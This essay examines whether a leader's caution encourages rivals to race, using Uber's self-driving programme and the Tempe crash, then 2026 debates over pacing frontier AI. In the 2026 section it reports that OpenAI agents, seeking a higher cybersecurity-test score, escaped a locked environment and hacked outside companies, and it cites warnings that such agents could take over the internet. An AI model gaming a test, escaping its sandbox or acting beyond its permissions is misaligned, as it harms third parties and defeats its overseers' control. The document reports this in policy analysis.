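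Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009. Uber set up its own unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015. Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, said he believed Google was the farthest ahead but that every company was still a while away from putting self-driving cars on the roads, according to Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick says Uber needs self-driving cars*.

Documents from a later lawsuit include notes that John Bares, the head of Uber's unit, took in September 2015 about "increasing pressure" to make up Google's seven-year head start and to deploy 100,000 driverless cars in 2020. In notes from a later meeting, he wrote that Kalanick wanted "the cheat codes" and "all of their data", Naked Security reported.

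Kalanick explained the urgency in August 2016, saying that if Uber was not at least "tied for first", the leader would offer a far cheaper or better ride service and "Uber is no longer a thing". Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Here's Why Uber Is So Aggressive and In a Hurry*, contrasted this with Lyft, Uber's smaller American rival, which seemed content with second place in ride-hailing and argued that the market had room for more than one company. Lyft could see Google's caution just as clearly, so that caution can't by itself explain Uber's hurry. Kalanick's belief that the winner would take everything explains more of it.

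Kalanick was describing what Armstrong and colleagues would call an enmity close to 1, at which a follower gains nothing from the leader's safety. Google's slow pace could still have made overtaking look easier. But by his own reasoning, he would have had at least as much cause to hurry if Google had been faster, because the outcome he feared would have been closer.

That month Uber announced that it would begin testing self-driving taxis in central Pittsburgh, ahead of Google and its other competitors, though Kalanick admitted that Uber was behind on the technology. The launch showed that Uber was willing to put passengers in unfinished cars, but it didn't show that Uber had caught up, because the cars had human operators who could take over.

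### The evidence from Waymo v. Uber

Uber also tried to catch up by hiring. In January 2016 Anthony Levandowski, one of the most important engineers on Google's project, left to found a self-driving truck company, Otto. Uber bought it months later for $680 million. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had taken trade secrets and that Uber had plotted with him to use them.

Private messages between Kalanick and Levandowski became evidence. Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* (2017) reported that Uber handed them over only after several complaints from Waymo. In February 2016, Kalanick agreed with Levandowski that "second place is first looser" (Levandowski's spelling). Levandowski later wrote that they should "take all the shortcuts we can find", according to CBS News. These lines are less damning than they sound, because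 a shortcut in engineering need not be unsafe. The Register's *Laser sauce, cheat code, jam seshs* (2018) reported Kalanick's testimony that "cheat codes" meant "elegant solutions" that nobody had thought of. Waymo's lawyers took the phrase to mean cheating.

All these remarks are about Google's lead and the consequences of coming second, and none describes Google's safety precautions as an opportunity. Levandowski's time at Google is the closest thing to evidence of a link between those precautions and Uber's effort to catch up. He had argued with colleagues there over risks he took in road tests, and before he left he had begun to feel that the project had stalled. This means Uber hired a man who knew Google's precautions firsthand and found them frustrating. His discontent had several causes, though, including his own ambitions and arguments among executives.

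Google was not always careful either. According to former executives, its cars had more than a dozen accidents in the project's early years, at least three of them serious. Google also wasn't holding back a finished product, as it arguably was with LaMDA. Much of its slowness came from the difficulty of making a car drive itself, a problem Uber would also have to solve.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never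 as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, to allow for false alarms and give the operator time to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash.

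Uber had weakened three safeguards that might have helped. The table gives its reasons and the changes it made before it resumed testing.

| Safeguard | What Uber did before the crash | Uber's reason | What Uber did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second operator in the car | Removed the second operator in September–October 2017 | A new tablet simplified the work, and one operator per car allowed more test cars | Restored the second operator |
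| Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking | Turned both off whenever Uber's software was driving | The two radar systems could interfere, and the brakes could receive conflicting commands | Changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's systems on |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed it by a second, and braked hard only if that could prevent the crash | False alarms could cause needless violent manoeuvres | Removed the delay, and allowed hard braking to soften a crash |

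Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Volvo's own braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber most clearly traded safety for speed when it removed the second operator from its self-driving cars. Working in separate cars, the same two people could cover twice as many miles, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. But the remaining operator had to both watch the road and record the car's problems, which one engineer compared to looking at a phone 10 to 15% of the time. One safety driver emailed the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, with concerns about the change.

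Uber had other warnings. In March 2017 the news site Recode obtained internal documents showing that human drivers had to take over from Uber's software much more often than from other companies' software (Fortune, 2018). Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving division, emailed senior managers about safety problems. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reported that he had warned of frequent accidents.

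### Competition or bad management?

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to prepare for people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB did not cite competition with Waymo as a cause or contributing factor.

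An accident investigation would not necessarily look for commercial motives, so the omission doesn't prove that competition was irrelevant. Pressure to catch up helps explain why Uber wanted more cars on the road with fewer people in them. It explains the other failures less well, because correcting them would have barely slowed Uber down. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It had no safety division, and it gave a safety manager's duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. It also seldom applied its drug-testing policy.

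Outside commentators also mostly blamed management. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* described "a cascade of poor design decisions", lax corporate governance and limited public oversight. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Brad Templeton argued that every prototype makes dangerous mistakes, so the main fault lay in how Uber chose and supervised its safety drivers. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reported that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said those words to employees several times at one meeting.

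The two explanations can both be right. Managers under pressure to log more test miles may neglect to hire a safety manager or watch camera footage. But a company without rivals can neglect these things too, and the documents can't show how Uber would have behaved if Google had been less careful or had never built a car. They support the narrower conclusion that Uber felt far behind, believed second place was worthless, and removed at least one precaution to test more.

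### What became of the two car programmes

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When it resumed in December 2018, it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with up to 45 before. Uber had removed the second operator to gather more miles, but after the crash it did no testing on public roads for nine months and then ran a much smaller programme.

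Uber's self-driving unit never caught up. In 2020 The Information reported that a manager in the unit had complained to Khosrowshahi by email that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers". Many people at Uber expected the unit to lose to its rivals. Uber sold it to Aurora, another developer, that December, according to Everything-PR's *Uber's Self-Driving Arc* (2017, updated 2026).

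Waymo's documented response to Uber's challenge was to sue rather than cut its own testing. The companies settled in February 2018, a month before the crash that killed Herzberg, with Uber giving Waymo shares worth $245 million. Waymo later carried paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Uber began offering other companies' self-driving cars through its app, including Waymo's in Phoenix from 2023.

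## The 2026 dispute over whether one developer can slow down alone

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. By then, the leading American developers had spent months calling for slower progress, nearly always on the condition that everyone slowed together. Opponents of slowing down first argued that rivals would overtake a careful company or country.

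### What the developers asked for, and what they offered

Calls for a slowdown grew after a security breach. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

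A week later, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. A policy specialist who had talked to many of them told her that they wanted the option of slowing down, not a pause. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

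Altman told reporters on 29 July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI development, and that pacing it was "in everyone's interest". He had also said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. He did not offer in either case to have OpenAI slow down first.

Amodei was more specific in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face breach might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

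- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was letting outside evaluators monitor it. It did not yet offer to slow down by itself. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

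Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed with the essay within hours, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Agreeing required little of them, since nobody had yet asked them to give up a training run.

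Trent thought the proposal protected Anthropic's business from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The suspicion is reasonable, because if everyone slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. A follower could therefore accept all the warnings about the danger and still see the proposal as a way to keep it behind. That complaint is much harder to make about a leader that slows down alone.

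### Anthropic's six-week delay

The November announcement is the clearest case in 2026 of a leader visibly delaying its own work. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to copy the model) and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, the largest on record, so the company also had new shareholders to answer to.

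*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic was three months ahead and lost the full six weeks, half its lead would be gone.

The real loss may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought the estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November. On that estimate, a rival might release a new model first without gaining much ground in research, and would have little reason to cut its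 own tests.

Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, a step that attracted less attention but could matter more. Lifland projected that if the wait stayed in force as AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays all come from a forecasting model with wide margins of error.

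OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The response was friendly, but a public statement is little evidence of a company's training schedule, and a decision to speed up or slow down would take weeks or months to become visible. Amodei disclosed the delay after part of it had already passed. Rivals made their November plans without knowing about it, so only changes they make from December onwards could be responses to it.

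It is harder to tell from earlier delays in 2026 how rivals respond to caution. OpenAI stopped training in July because its own system had broken out. Amodei argued in response that every frontier company should act as if the same thing had happened to it, and pointed out that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. OpenAI's incident was therefore evidence of a danger Anthropic shared, which is a reason to slow down. Anthropic's longest documented delay came four months later, but there is no evidence that OpenAI's incident caused it.

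The US government also imposed some delays. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities, Nolan reported. Anthropic's suspension gave OpenAI less of an opening than a voluntary delay would have, because the same officials then restricted OpenAI.

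### The objection within one country

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker explained why a pause by the leaders might make everyone less safe. Developers reduce risk by taking expensive steps, such as closer monitoring during training or a delay when something looks wrong. To afford these, Decker (2026) argued in *Three Points About AI Safety*, they need some market power and a lead over the trailing companies. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up, and companies would "take on riskier strategies". (The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

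He was supporting the writer Scott Alexander, who had coined the name "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for the view that companies and countries worried about AI should stop, and that worried employees should resign, whatever their rivals do. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his case in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants a global pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks, many of the good outcomes depend on companies that care about alignment still being in front.

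Those companies would build a powerful system early, spend their lead making it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Alexander objects to stopping without a plan for what happens if the others carry on, not to pausing as such. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he puts a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

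### The objection about China

The international version has had powerful supporters in both American parties. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects several of their statements. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States pauses for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Republican Senator Ted Cruz wants to "outrace" China in innovation and avoid European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has said that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went furthest, saying of military AI that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

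Amodei accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also thinks that halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He is more sympathetic to pacing but complains that nobody has defined it, which matters because a rival can't match a slowdown without knowing what would count as one.

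Hardly any of this depends on the rival seeing that the other side has slowed down. A company that secretly stopped training would be overtaken just as surely, and a Chinese developer would gain the same ground on an American one even if it didn't know why the gap was closing. Even Decker's riskier strategies come from a closer race, not from a follower noticing an opportunity. If the objection is right, a slower leader will lose its lead, and total risk may rise if the new leader is careless. But the objection gives little reason to expect the caution to backfire in any of the three senses.

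Most of the replies, by contrast, depend on visibility.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a lone pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposes that one leading company publicly stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If others didn't follow, the company would resume training.

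The condition limits the damage. Suppose a company with a three-month lead pauses for six weeks while its rivals gain a day on it every day. If nobody joins, it resumes work with a six-week lead. It can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

A company that makes such an offer has to judge whether its rivals have responded, and the evidence may be unclear. Irving admits this difficulty and argues that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about each other's intentions, so a conditional pause is not necessarily easier to get than a simple one. A rival could also exploit the condition by announcing its own pause to keep the leader from resuming, while continuing in secret.

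Lifland wants to use a pause in a similar way between countries. The United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

This relies on the danger being shared. China has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, and an expensive American pause might be more convincing than a speech about the risks. But Hegseth's remark shows that an official can acknowledge the risk of misaligned AI and still prefer speed. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the follower keeps racing unless it estimates for itself that the harm is high enough, and Chinese leaders might not draw the intended conclusion from an American pause.

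Amodei explains differently why rivals would copy a careful leader, and calls his account the "Race to the Top". He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. The race models leave out this mechanism, which makes caution a strategic complement because a rival that ignores a popular precaution loses staff.

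The evidence for this recruitment mechanism is mostly Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some recruits name a safety practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance. He also objects that Anthropic has to race in order to lead by example, which pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". The mechanism probably also works better for a visible safety practice than for a long delay, since researchers may not want to join a company that has stopped training new models.

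### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Companies could slow down together more easily if they could check on each other. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could probably tell whether a large training run had started, which would make Irving's conditional pause harder to cheat on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, slowing down together works only if firms quickly notice when one of them starts to race.

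Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House has called for similar steps across the industry. But the evaluators' main job is to check safety practices and report incidents. Rivals would learn about a company's pace only if the evaluators were allowed to publish it.

The United States and China have much less to build on. Amodei notes that the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could spread news of a shared danger, but it wouldn't reveal a secret training run. The March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also expresses more optimism about domestic regulation than about restraint between countries, though its author thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

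### Whether the lead is long enough to spend

A leader can also argue that it is far enough ahead to allow some caution. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and enough of an advantage over it to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips.

By his own estimates, the lead would probably be too short. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but in November he put the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Even if the United States used all of that lead to slow down, it would fall short of the time he wants unless export controls lengthened the lead or China slowed down too. Lifland is more pessimistic. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development,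 longer than any plausible lead, so he considers an agreement with China likely to be necessary.

Leads between companies are even smaller. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month by then.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to saving up a lead at all. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic one, because in both, people who regard themselves as the good side accelerate to have room to be careful later. The objection is strongest when the lead is short. If a company speeds up to gain a month and its rivals speed up in response, it may reach the dangerous stage earlier with no more time to spend there.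 A company that already has a lead and declines to extend it avoids this problem.

### Whether there is a race to lose

Law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the premise that one side can win. Competition over AI, they point out, has no endpoint like the Moon landing that ended the space race. A lead in military AI would be temporary unless the leader used it to conquer or permanently disable its rival. In business, customers can switch between models according to price, speed and reliability, so being first may not be worth much for long.

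They also argue that a leader's progress helps its competitors. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept quiet about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

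If knowledge leaks this fast, a leader that slows down also slows its followers, as in Gan's model of two countries. But leaks also keep leads short, so a follower can more easily overtake a leader that pauses. A leader that delays a release at least avoids showing everyone else what works.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge one exception: a lead could last if AI improved itself so quickly that a small advantage compounded. They doubted this in May because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and chips and electricity would become bottlenecks. Four months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His account makes the exception harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that a leader could pull away for good, since its rivals are automating their research too.

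Their advice rests partly on the point about finish lines and partly on a warning that talk of a race can create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. By the same reasoning, a country that visibly held back would give its rival one less reason to hurry.

### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some frameworks include exceptions for competition. Companies revise them often, so later versions may differ from the ones described here.

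OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser, stating only that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

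Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a comparable exception. If a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

All three documents let a company weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's recklessness, but not a rival's caution. A rival's visible caution would help keep the safeguards in place because it removes the excuse for weakening them. On paper, these clauses make caution a strategic complement, meaning that one company's caution encourages the other's. But a follower could still take advantage of a leader's delay in ways the rules allow, such as moving staff from safety research to a product launch.

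Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that a new version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, promised to delay development if the company's leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If a trailing rival slowed down, Anthropic's leaders would be more likely to believe they were ahead, so the rival's caution would again encourage Anthropic's. But if Anthropic delayed for long enough, it might lose its lead, and the promise to delay would no longer apply.

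OpenAI has also pledged that if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, the company will pause development until it can build better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

### The antitrust suit

Competition law makes it risky for companies to promise each other that they will slow down. In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) then warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. In September, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver.

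On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

Under US law, a company that decides by itself to match a competitor has not made an agreement, even if it watched the competitor closely. Plaintiffs can still use public statements as evidence of an agreement. A company that announces a delay therefore faces less legal risk than one that says it will slow down if its rivals do, because the conditional statement looks more like an invitation to agree. Amodei described Anthropic's measures in November as "voluntary and unilateral".

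That puts the law at odds with much of the strategic advice. Irving's pause depends on telling rivals that it will end unless they join, and a rival that hears only about an unconditional delay has less reason to slow down too. An American waiver could make conditional offers safer, but it would not settle the question in Europe, where Constantin observes that there is nobody to ask for one. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposed in November would avoid the problem in the United States, because companies would not need to agree among themselves on a speed limit already set by law.
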